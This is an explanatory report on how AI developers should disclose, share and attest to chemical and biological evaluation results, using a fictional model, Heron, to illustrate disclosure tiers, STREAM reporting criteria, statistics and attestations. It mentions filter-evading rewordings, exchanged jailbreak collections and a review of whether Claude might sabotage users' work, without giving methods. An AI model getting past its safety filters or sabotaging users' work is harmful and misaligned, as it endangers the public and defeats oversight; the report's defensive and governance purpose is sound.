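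The Canadian government post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, recommends as much transparency as possible, with deliberate exceptions for dangerous datasets and methods of attack. If evaluators cannot release a dataset, they should describe how they created and checked the questions, and perhaps add invented examples. This advice will differ most from the Forum's when nobody is sure whether a detail is dangerous, because the Forum requires confidence that a detail is safe before sharing it widely, while ISED favors sharing unless there is a reason not to.

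### Legal limits on sharing

The law may restrict a finding even if the developer thinks it is safe to publish. NIST points to export controls, including Category XIV of the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which covers chemical and biological agents. These regulations apply to technical data as well as goods, and sharing such data with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. If a finding contains controlled data, a confidential briefing to a trusted network with foreign members could break the law.

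NIST also refers to a 2024 US policy on dual-use research (research with both peaceful and harmful applications). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) replaced that policy on 20 July 2026, according to the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR, 2026). The new policy bans federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous and could have serious consequences for society. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, interprets the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

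The new policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the US government considers a concern. Most AI evaluations therefore fall outside the ban. The policy applies if researchers plan to make a dangerous agent designed with the help of a computer. The administration chose to have an interagency group monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning funding for it, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

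Laboratory uplift studies need more care. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, so a university would probably have to check an uplift study even if an AI company paid for it. The U.S. Government also tells research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security.

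These rules may change soon. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance on applying the policy, and a working group will consider further measures, including some for privately funded research.

Classification can also prevent publication. Since 1985, the US government has aimed to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, relying mainly on classification for the exceptions. A private developer cannot classify its own results, but if a government agency supplies classified intelligence about attackers while helping to design a test, the developer cannot publish anything that would reveal it.

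### Sorting eight findings

Suppose that a fictional developer, Northlake, has tested a fictional model called Heron. The table applies the Forum's tiers to eight invented findings.

| Finding | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tests examined whether Heron helps people with basic training to solve laboratory problems | Public | States the research question in general terms |
| Heron answered 61% of 300 private questions correctly, and human experts averaged 54% | Public | An overall score and a human baseline give an attacker little help |
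| In a study of 40 biology students, those using Heron did slightly better, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect | Public | Readers need the participants' background and the study's limits |
| Northlake rates the risk as high with Heron's filters off and moderate with them on | Public | Gives overall risk levels before and after safeguards |
| Testers spent 120 hours on elicitation, and their best prompts raised the score by nine points | Effort public; prompts for trusted networks | The prompts could help someone get more out of the model |
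| Heron helped most at one particular stage of the threat model | Trusted networks | Would direct attackers to that stage |
| One way of rewording a request gets past the filter | Private until Northlake fixes it | An attacker could use it immediately |
| Heron improved after training on a particular collection of laboratory manuals | Private | Others could train a model on the same collection |

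Results drawn from the same test answers can belong in different tiers, depending on how much detail they give. Heron's average score is harmless, but a breakdown by stage of the threat model could help someone misuse the model. Northlake should also consider what its publications reveal when read together. If it publishes a slightly different average for each new version and explains which questions it dropped, a reader may be able to reconstruct the breakdown.

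A company that builds a product on Heron would want to hear about the filter problem at once. The Frontier Model Forum allows Northlake to tell the company in confidence, provided the information affects a decision the company has to make. The company could then restrict access or add its own filter while Northlake worked on a fix.

Northlake also wants to publish an example question. In outline, the original is:

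> A technician is growing [named organism] by [named method]. At [named step], [specific fault] appears. Which of these four changes would correct it? [Four options]

After redaction it becomes:

> A technician is growing a microorganism by a standard method, and a fault appears at one step. Which of four changes would correct it? [Details and options removed]

Readers of the redacted version can still see that the question is multiple-choice and tests troubleshooting, but they can no longer judge how hard it is or whether the wrong answers are tempting. Northlake could help them by writing an equally difficult question about baker's yeast, similar to the invented examples ISED suggests. It should also check the surrounding text for clues, because removing an organism's name achieves little if the question still mentions the date and place of a famous outbreak.

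### When disclosure depends on the result

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers normally name the models they tested, unless the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. If a model crosses a capability threshold, a developer may choose to publish little more than the model's overall risk level. Withholding details is sensible in each case taken alone, but if a developer does so only when the results are bad, readers can infer a bad result from the missing details.

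A developer might have 100 models, 20 of which have a dangerous capability. If it withholds detailed results for those 20, and for 4 others for unrelated reasons, anyone who notices that a model's details are missing can work out that the model has a 20 in 24 chance of being dangerous, or about 83%. Withholding the same details for every model would reveal nothing, and the chance would stay at 20%. Attackers can make this calculation as easily as customers can. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable and try harder to find it.

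The leak matters less if the developer has already announced a high risk level, since the missing details then add little. A conspicuous gap is worse because it draws attention to the area the developer wanted to hide, as when a card gives scores for nine areas of biology but omits a tenth that appeared in earlier cards.

A rule that makes publication depend on the results can also hide weak evidence. A developer might withhold an uplift study because the findings are dangerous, or because it recruited too few people and gave them too little time, and outsiders could not tell which. McCaslin and colleagues point out that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests. These cases do not show that AI developers are doing the same, but they are a good reason not to let a company decide, after seeing a result, whether anyone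 else may examine it.

One remedy is to set the publication rule before testing. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. A developer could also register in advance what it will publish whatever the result and what it will always withhold. It could allow time-limited exceptions for weaknesses that have not been fixed.

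A fixed rule about which findings to publish has to be safe for the worst possible result. If a developer would not publish a breakdown of results for a dangerous model, it must also withhold the breakdown for harmless ones, and deployers lose information that could have reassured them. Independent reviewers can make up for part of this loss by attesting to what the withheld evidence shows.

Another remedy is to demand more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. Some experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted favour this. If the claim is true, the results should contain less that could help an attacker. Outsiders also need the details to check the claim, and the developer has more to gain from making it falsely, because it can then avoid costly safeguards.

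Publishing all the evidence that a model falls below a threshold works best when the model is clearly weak. Even then, the test questions may be hazardous, even if the model answered them all wrongly. A model can also exceed one threshold but fall below a higher one, as Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did. Publishing all the evidence that such a model falls below the higher threshold could expose details of what put it above the lower one.

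### Caution and commercial secrecy

Critics suspect that some developers use safety as an excuse to protect their business. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy. The Forum's tiers make the two motives hard to separate because they group proprietary benchmarks with hazardous datasets. The Forum also gives both commercial and safety reasons for keeping training data private.

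Too much caution can also be dangerous because, as Lewis and colleagues conclude, it can get in the way of assessing a risk. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually studied the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. A faulty chemical or biological evaluation could likewise go uncorrected if nobody outside the company can examine it.

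Biosecurity specialists reply that a developer can release a withheld detail later but cannot take back a published one. A detail that is harmless today may become dangerous as laboratory techniques get cheaper. Lewis and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. Publication can also spread a finding far beyond its original readers. Esvelt (2018) writes in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that media coverage spelled out the implications after scientists published methods for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch.

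The specialists' argument for withholding information is strong for hazardous test questions, detailed threat models and ways around a filter. It is much weaker for the number of participants in a study, the hours spent on elicitation or whether the filters were on. These facts would hardly help an attacker, and deployers need them to interpret the results. A developer that withholds them for safety should have to explain why disclosing them would be dangerous.

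Developers may also withhold test questions so that future models cannot train on them. ISED recommends keeping a large share of questions private for this purpose. A system card could label the reason for each omission as a hazard, a trade secret or a protected test, so that readers know which justification to challenge.

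## Writing up a result so that outsiders can judge it

A developer has to describe the findings it publishes in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. The most detailed guide for chemical and biological benchmarks is STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions in a test and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

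### How STREAM works

STREAM grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, had made for analysing reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each expanded the checklist separately, then merged their drafts. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. They chose these experts for their experience with transparency standards, chemical and biological evaluation design, or misuse research. Five people also scored two real reports with a near-final version to check that their grades would be similar.

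Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further details that bring the score to a full point. A report that lacks part of the minimum gets no points for that criterion, even if it includes some of the further details. Most criteria apply to each benchmark separately, but the five on interpretation can cover the whole report. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so a multiple-choice test with a human comparison group has to meet only 20 of the 28. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it gets less than full credit on any applicable criterion.

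STREAM covers benchmarks and only partly fits uplift studies and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The scorer looks at a single document, so a human baseline in a benchmark's original paper gets no credit if the system card leaves it out. This keeps the evidence in one place for readers, but a low score doesn't prove that the information is unpublished, so a deployer should still check the original paper.

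STREAM also grades only the reporting. A developer can earn full marks for honestly describing a badly designed test or a dangerous model, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

They called this version 1 and expected to revise it, but no second version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Newer guidance addresses some of the same topics for AI tests in general. NIST's AI 800-2 draft has a section on analysing and reporting benchmark results. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, advises outside evaluators on automated tests but does not cover uplift studies, expert assessments or the interpretation of results.

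### The six groups of criteria

| Group | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | Type of attacker, type of agent and capability of concern; whether a score could be strong evidence either way; an example question and answer, redacted if necessary | Why the test suits the threat, and its main limitations; the exact threshold, the reason for it and when the developer set it; whether the example is typical |
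| Test construction and grading (9) | Number of questions; answer format; who designed the test; who or what graded open-ended answers, and how; how far graders agreed, or whether anyone checked an automated grader | How the developer chose a subset of questions; departures from the designer's method; checks on the answer key; how graders settled disagreements; a statistic for agreement |
| Elicitation (3) | Model versions tested; safeguards in place and attempts to get around them; prompts, tools and sampling in outline | How the tested version differs from the released one; effort spent on getting around safeguards; effect of refusals; example prompts and limits on computing time |
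| Performance (3) | Average or best score; a measure of uncertainty; results under other major test conditions | Number of runs; whether this was the highest score under any condition; whether the developer checked for test questions in the training data |
| Baseline (5) | Number, qualifications and scores of human participants, with their time and resources; or the reason for having none, and another comparison | Recruitment; uncertainty in the human score; differences from the model's test; incentives; or support for the reason given, and the weaknesses of the substitute |
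| Interpretation (5) | Conclusion and its effect on decisions; results that would have meant a higher risk level; likely improvement soon after release; time allowed for review; any notable disagreements | Which tests counted most; whether the developer registered its conditions in advance; when a model might reach the next threshold; how the developer handled disagreements |

The threat-relevance criteria stop readers from treating every high score in biology as a sign of danger. In the invented examples that accompany STREAM, a developer explains that laboratory troubleshooting matters because specialised technique is a major barrier for novices, but admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers probably wouldn't use. The example question also helps readers interpret a score, because it shows what kind of task the model faced. *What do model reports say about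 their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans.

Answer format can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model chose a single answer. SecureBio, which had designed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which required them to find every correct option. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI could not have cited SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after OpenAI's report, but a sentence saying that the single-answer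 format was easier would still have helped.

Grading can distort a score in either direction. A rubric that rejects correct answers in unusual units makes a model look weaker than it is, while an automated grader may score answers from its own model family too highly. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. STREAM requires only that the developer disclose whether it made such a comparison.

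A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, that it refused, or that the testers made little effort. The elicitation criteria help readers tell these apart. They also help readers avoid assuming that a model always performs best without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two CB tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training that produced the unrestricted version had damaged its abilities. They therefore recommend testing both versions.

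The average score describes typical behaviour, but an attacker may need only one good answer, so the best score matters too. Test conditions can greatly change either figure. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model that averages 47% reaches 64% when testers give it extra tools and time and keep the best of five answers. A reader who knew only the average would underestimate what a patient user could get from the model.

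The claim that a model "beats experts" depends on who the experts were and how hard they tried. If they worked outside their field or had no incentive to do well, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. Leaving humans out can make the model look safer than it is. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on three more, although on one of the six the experts had taken a harder version. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can report a small increase each time while the total risk becomes large.

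The last group addresses whether the results affected the decision. If a developer cannot name a result that would have raised its risk rating, its tests may have been irrelevant to that rating. The review period matters too, because a team that gets the results two days before launch has little chance to act on them. The forecast will be most useful to deployers. Users often find ways to improve a model's performance after release, so STREAM requires developers to forecast performance three to six months ahead, or 12 to 24 months for open-weight models, which they can't recall.

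### What a score of 62% can show

A score below a rule-out threshold is evidence that a model lacks an ability, though a model that cannot do one step of a project could still help an attacker who can do that step unaided. A score above the threshold is only a reason to run harder tests, because the model may still fail the real task, which is harder.

Suppose Northlake, the fictional developer of Heron, writes a new test of 100 multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting. It sets a rule-out threshold of 60%, the average score of a group of science undergraduates. Heron gets 62 questions right.

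Those 100 questions are a sample of all the similar questions Northlake could have written, and Heron might have scored higher or lower on another sample. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors above and below the 62% score gives a 95% interval of about 52.5% to 71.5%. With 400 questions and the same score, the standard error halves and the interval shrinks to about 57% to 67%.

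| Questions | 95% interval for a score of 62% | Highest score with its whole interval below 60% | Lowest score with its whole interval above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% to 71.5% | 50% | 70% |
| 400 | 57% to 67% | 55% | 65% |

Northlake cannot rule out the capability in either case. It also hasn't shown that Heron has the capability, or even that Heron is better than the undergraduates at questions of this kind, because both intervals include 60%. Northlake would need roughly 2,300 questions for a score of 62% to be clearly above the threshold.

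If human experts average 70%, the 100-question result is consistent with Heron being as good as they are. The 400-question result makes this unlikely, provided the experts' average is reliable. The undergraduates' average also has a margin of error, so the threshold is less exact than it looks.

If Heron had scored 58% on the short test, Northlake might have announced that it was below the 60% threshold. But the interval would have run from about 48% to 68%, so the score would have been weak support for a claim of strong evidence. A developer should therefore decide before testing whether the score itself or the top of the interval has to be below 60%.

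It should also specify what the interval measures. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its guidance on statistics for AI tests, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula gives a valid interval for the wider population but too wide an interval for the fixed set. The wider population is the one that matters for ruling out a capability, because attackers won't ask exactly those 100 questions. Running the test several times would make the estimate more precise by averaging out variation in Heron's answers to each question, but Northlake would still have only 100 questions. The questions also need to be varied because, as NAAIMES points out, quirks shared by many of them can affect the result.

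### A poor entry and a good one

Northlake could report its result like this:

> Heron scored 62% on an internal biology benchmark, close to our threshold. We saw no sign of expert-level ability and consider the risk low.

"Close to" conceals that Heron scored above the threshold. The second sentence has no support, because the interval extends past the experts' average. A reader also cannot tell how many questions there were or whether Heron refused some of them. A better entry would be:

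> This test concerns a small group of novices, with at most an undergraduate science education, trying to make a known biological agent. It has 100 multiple-choice questions about faults in common laboratory procedures. Two microbiologists with PhDs wrote the questions and two others checked the answers. The annex contains a harmless example of typical difficulty. Before testing, we told an outside evaluator that we would count a 95% interval entirely below 60%, the average score of 40 science undergraduates, as strong evidence that Heron lacks this ability. That would have required a score of 50% or lower. We tested the released version of Heron with its filters off and without search or other tools, after testers had spent 30 hours improving the prompts. Heron refused no questions and scored 62% in a single run (95% interval for questions of this kind, 52.5% to 71.5%). Twelve microbiologists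 averaged 70% (64% to 76%) in eight hours, with internet access but no AI. This result does not rule out the ability or show that Heron would help a novice in a laboratory. We are keeping the biology filters on for all customers while we prepare a larger test and an uplift study.

The better entry gives an attacker almost no help. It also shows the weaknesses of the test, which has few questions and which Northlake ran only once. The company that sells the laboratory assistant can see that Northlake tested Heron without a search tool. The laboratory assistant has one, so the company knows that the score may understate what its customers could do.

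### Reporting uplift studies and expert assessments

STREAM's appendix on uplift studies draws on interviews with people who have run them. NIST suggests disclosing the sample-size calculation and a power analysis, which estimates how large an effect must be for the study to detect it.

Northlake's earlier study of 40 biology students shows why these matter. Suppose that 4 of the 20 students without Heron completed the task, and 6 of the 20 with it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −17 to +37, so Heron might have lowered the students' success rate or nearly tripled it. In one of STREAM's invented examples, an uplift of 30 points counts towards a higher risk rating, and the interval includes an effect that large. "No significant difference" is therefore an inadequate summary of a small study. With 200 students in each group and the same success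 rates, the interval would be about 2 to 18 points.

The report should define "novice" and describe how the developer recruited participants, what education they had, and how much experience they had with biology and AI. Some organisations use their own employees, or only people with security clearances. AI company staff may be better with computers than many attackers, and people with clearances may know far more about weapons. NIST suggests measuring skill with a preliminary test instead of relying on participants' own descriptions.

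The tools available to the comparison group are just as important. Search engines now include AI-written answers, so a group with ordinary internet access may get some help from AI unless the researchers block it. Participants may also consult a chatbot at home or exchange tips with people in the other group. This tends to shrink the measured uplift and make the model look safer. Developers should report how they monitored participants, what they did to stop the groups sharing information, and any breaches they noticed. In laboratory studies, one participant can also contaminate equipment and spoil the next person's samples.

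Participants given the model may use it badly. For example, some don't realise that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants should have training or previous experience with AI if the study is meant to measure the most a model can do. But if only the group with the model is trained, the training may also teach them some biology, which would exaggerate the uplift. The report should cover the training, the models and tools provided, and whether the safeguards were on.

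Readers also need to know how the developer chose the task, whether experts helped design it, and how long participants had. Many of the interviewees doubted that testing whether people can plan an attack on paper reveals much about whether they could carry one out. If a study compresses weeks of work into hours, NIST recommends either narrowing the task or increasing the time allowed in proportion. It also suggests measuring speed and confidence, because a model could make people faster or more determined without changing how many finish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend borrowing from medicine's CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials until the field has its own reporting standard.

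A report on an expert assessment should include the rubric and the experts' backgrounds, because an answer that helps a virologist can be useless to a beginner. STREAM's grading criteria also suggest reporting details such as the number of experts, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they disagreed. If an expert panel and a benchmark give conflicting results, NIST advises caution, because wrongly concluding that a model is harmless could have very serious consequences.

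### Box-ticking and cost

A checklist this long could lead developers to fill in boxes without telling readers much, and it adds work for safety teams that often face tight release deadlines. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by cutting items with no clear value to outside reviewers and replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask about the question-writers' expertise and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, rather than how the developer made the test.

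To limit the work of reporting, the criteria mostly cover facts that a careful evaluator would already have. In the sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many criteria. A three-page template lets developers describe details that apply to several evaluations once, and outside evaluators can fill in the parts they know best. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if an independent party has seen them and provides a public attestation.

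These measures make empty answers harder to write, but a developer can still earn full credit for a check it never did. For example, it can briefly explain why it didn't compare its automated grader with human experts. Some details are required only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has wrongly skipped one. Every criterion also carries the same weight, so stating the number of questions in one line earns as much as explaining what would have proved the conclusion wrong.

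Scoring a report against STREAM takes more judgement than its designers hoped. Reed and colleagues, all three of whom helped write STREAM, found some subjectivity unavoidable when they applied it to real reports. For most tests, two of them scored independently, and then all three met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote. A deployer that has one employee score a report in an afternoon will get rougher results.

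The falsification criterion may be the hardest to meet, and none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined met it. Developers often weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't easily write down every combination in advance. Reed and colleagues propose that developers publish an indicative list of results that would suggest a higher risk, while remaining free to change their interpretation. This is more realistic than a fixed rule, but it lets developers explain away unwelcome results.

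Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) support the objection about cost in *Evaluation Cards*, arguing that manual checklists duplicate work and that developers have seldom adopted them. They built a system that collects published benchmark information automatically. When they applied it to about 100,000 results from 5,816 models, they found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same result, the outside parties had supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

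Automatic collection could spare developers from copying out the size and format of a public benchmark. But it cannot recover unpublished information, and many CB tests are private. Only the people who ran such a test know how much time the experts had or how many questions the model refused, so they still have to write these details down.

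## Sharing unpublished findings and having them confirmed

A developer has two main ways to use findings it cannot publish. It can give them in confidence to organisations that need them, such as a company whose product relies on a faulty filter. It can also show them to an independent party, which then publishes an attestation stating what it saw and concluded. With confidential sharing, only the recipients learn anything. The public can read an attestation but can't check its conclusion, so its value depends on how much the independent party saw and how free it was to disagree.

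### Who receives unpublished findings

ISED divides the audience for evaluation results into the public, trusted actors such as governments, and the developers or owners of the system. It suggests securely sending jailbreak methods (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) to the developer or a government institute. The laboratory-assistant company runs a system built on someone else's model, so it could argue that it counts as a system owner.

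NIST is clearer about deployers, advising developers to explain what companies building on a model should do to prevent misuse and how the safeguards differ between distribution channels. A company could act on this information without seeing test scores. If Northlake's biology filter covers its own service but not the copy of Heron on a cloud provider's servers, the laboratory-assistant company can choose the filtered service or add a filter.

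Developers may also give business customers more detail under contract, but there is almost no public evidence of how often they do so or what the customers learn. For example, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a life-science model, to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same trained parameters as GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer biology questions whose answers could also be used for harm. Applicants must show a legitimate purpose and adequate controls. Approved customers must limit access to authorised users and have a qualified person review the model's output before it influences experiments. It is not publicly known whether these customers also receive unpublished test results.

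More is known about sharing between developers. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats from particular attackers, and dangerous capabilities, including those relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations, strengthening safeguards or preparing for incidents. For example, a company could test its own filter against a jailbreak shared by a competitor, but could not use that jailbreak in its marketing.

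In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but does not describe any individual case. The full information-sharing agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

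Some members also run large cloud services that host other companies' models, so a few big hosts have access to this exchange, but smaller deployers do not. The Forum plans to extend the pilot to other frontier AI companies first and is exploring ways to share with governments.

| Recipient | What it may receive in confidence | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Warnings about weaknesses, and perhaps further test details | Published access conditions, but rarely the contracts |
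| Other frontier developers | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | The categories and permitted uses, but not the exchanges |
| Governments | Legally required reports such as the EU Model Report, voluntary briefings, early access to models | The legal duties and some test results |
| Outside evaluators | Unreleased models, unredacted reports | Whatever the evaluators publish |

NIST recommends that developers keep a summary of who has received information about their risk management and what kind of information each recipient got. This record is most useful when a finding turns out to be wrong. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected a score from SecureBio in the GPT-6 Astra system card, lowering it from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, GPT-6 Astra had been able to search the web during the test, while the models in the comparison had not. Anyone can look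 up the corrected card, but a customer who heard the old figure in a private briefing may never learn of the change unless the developer knows whom to tell.

### The industry's case for protecting test results

BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected when NIST's first draft recommended publishing evaluation processes and results. BSA argued that a regulator or customer can promise to keep a trade secret, but a public report offers no such protection. It added that test results may be irrelevant if the developer has since fixed the problem. BSA was also wary of giving outside experts open-ended access, which could expose proprietary technology, and thought internal teams could do much of the testing.

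BSA would rather have companies pass information down the supply chain, and it attached a template. A model developer would give the next company the model's intended use, known limitations, acceptable-use policy and a contact for reporting problems, among other things. The template covers the data used for testing but not the results. It does suggest that a company selling a finished AI system tell its customers about any testing of that system. Under this template, the laboratory-assistant company might give its customers more information about testing than it received from Northlake.

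BSA has a good argument for protecting private test questions and training methods, which cost a lot to produce. The argument is much weaker for an overall score or a refusal rate, because a competitor could learn little from either about how to build the model. NIST's revised draft still advises developers to publish results and as much detail about their methods as public safety allows. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

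BSA's point about confidentiality also supports attestation. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, the developer can instead show it to an evaluator that can keep it confidential.

### How flaws and misuse reports travel after release

After release, deployers often learn things the developer does not know. BSA explains that a developer serving a model over the internet may see some of its use. If customers reach the model through another company's product, the developer usually does not know who they are. When a customer runs the model on its own servers, the developer sees none of that use.

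BSA concluded that deployers are often better placed than developers to monitor misuse, but many software companies have promised not to look at their customers' data. NIST still advises developers to ask distribution channels to monitor for misuse and report back. A company selling a biology assistant can allow for such monitoring in its contracts by reserving the right to review requests flagged by its filter, rather than all requests.

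NIST also wants developers to publish a policy on how to report model flaws and how they will respond to reports. It recommends that they reward people who find flaws, and promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow the policy. For actual misuse, NIST recommends that developers decide which events to report, use a standard format, and share verified cases with incident databases and other developers.

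The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these voluntary exchanges from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set threshold. It warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange automatically triggers legal reporting duties. That concern is reasonable for early warnings and near misses, but it would be a poor reason to tell competitors about a serious incident while keeping it from the authority entitled to a report.

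If the laboratory-assistant company notices that a customer got an answer by rewording a refused request, it should send Northlake the exchange, the time, the product version and the filter settings through a secure channel. An ordinary support ticket could expose the method to dozens of employees. With these details, Northlake can reproduce the problem and warn its other deployers to use a stricter setting, without telling them how the method works. Other developers may need the method itself, because it could work on their models. Once Northlake has a fix, the laboratory-assistant company should test it in its own product, where different software surrounds the model.

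Under the Forum's tiers, Northlake can share the flaw more widely once it is fixed or a set period has passed, but Northlake needs to define "fixed" carefully. A repair on its own servers may not reach a copy at a cloud host, and it won't reach weights people have already downloaded. Northlake should therefore wait until the main hosts have installed the fix and other developers have had time to check their models.

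A deadline discourages a company from keeping a flaw secret by never fixing it. But publishing a working jailbreak at the deadline would be reckless if the flaw were still unfixed. Northlake could instead announce which versions are affected and how deployers can protect themselves, without describing the method. If naming the model would attract attackers, the Frontier Model Forum allows a more limited notice to trusted networks that some model is exploitable, without identifying the model or the method.

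Sharing and confirming findings doesn't help while nobody knows about a flaw. According to rud.is' blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier in August 2026 and raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Anyone who relied on the earlier rating was using one that Anthropic now considers too favourable. Nothing public shows whether business customers heard about the gap before the report came out.

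### What a useful attestation contains

STREAM accepts an independent party's public attestation in place of a sensitive detail, but that credit is worth only as much as the attestation. Northlake could publish this one:

> An independent expert has reviewed Northlake's confidential results and agrees that Heron is safe to release.

Readers don't know who the expert is, what the expert saw or what "safe" means. A better attestation would be:

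> From 2 to 20 March, three of our virologists examined Northlake's unpublished results for Heron version 2.1, including the scores for each stage of the threat model. We read all 300 questions and a random sample of 60 answers. We also reran 100 questions with the filters off, and our average was within three points of Northlake's. We agree that the results do not rule out the model giving novices meaningful help. We cannot confirm Northlake's view that the filters reduce the risk to moderate, because we had no time to test them against a determined attacker. Northlake paid our costs but no fee. It could ask us to remove trade secrets but not unfavourable findings. It asked us to remove one passage, which was not important to our conclusions.

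Deployers learn from this attestation that someone competent checked the test results and that nobody outside Northlake has properly tested the filters, without learning where Heron is most dangerous.

The version number matters because developers keep changing their models and reports. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR had seen an unredacted version and promised to update its review if changes in the final public version materially affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could revise a report after the review and keep the reviewer's endorsement.

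Readers also need to know whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies had no further redacted information that was important to METR's conclusions. A statement like this lets a deployer tell whether the redactions removed only details or also a reason for concern.

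### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's own rules

Evaluators have begun to agree on rules for this work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, planned to release a standard at its public launch, according to *AI Evaluator Forum*, an event notice from the nonprofit research lab Transluce. SecureBio helped write the standard, AEF-1, and has published an account of how it complies.

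SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for versions without filters or safety training, to see what an attacker could do after getting past those protections. It discloses which versions it received and says publicly if its access was insufficient.

AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest and the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods. SecureBio sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. It discloses the funding and keeps control of the methods, analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove a finding for making their model look bad. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

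SecureBio also keeps a separate set of tasks that no outside organisation sees and compares models' scores on those tasks with the others. A large gap could mean that a developer trained its model on the test. SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics, so that they cannot work on individual questions. It publishes corrections to its own reports and, where disclosure is appropriate, releases its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer does not control how the public hears about the results.

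These rules address most of the problems that made Northlake's first attestation useless. Their weak point is enforcement, because SecureBio reviews its own compliance with AEF-1. SecureBio also decides when disclosure is appropriate, and there is no fixed deadline for publication.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

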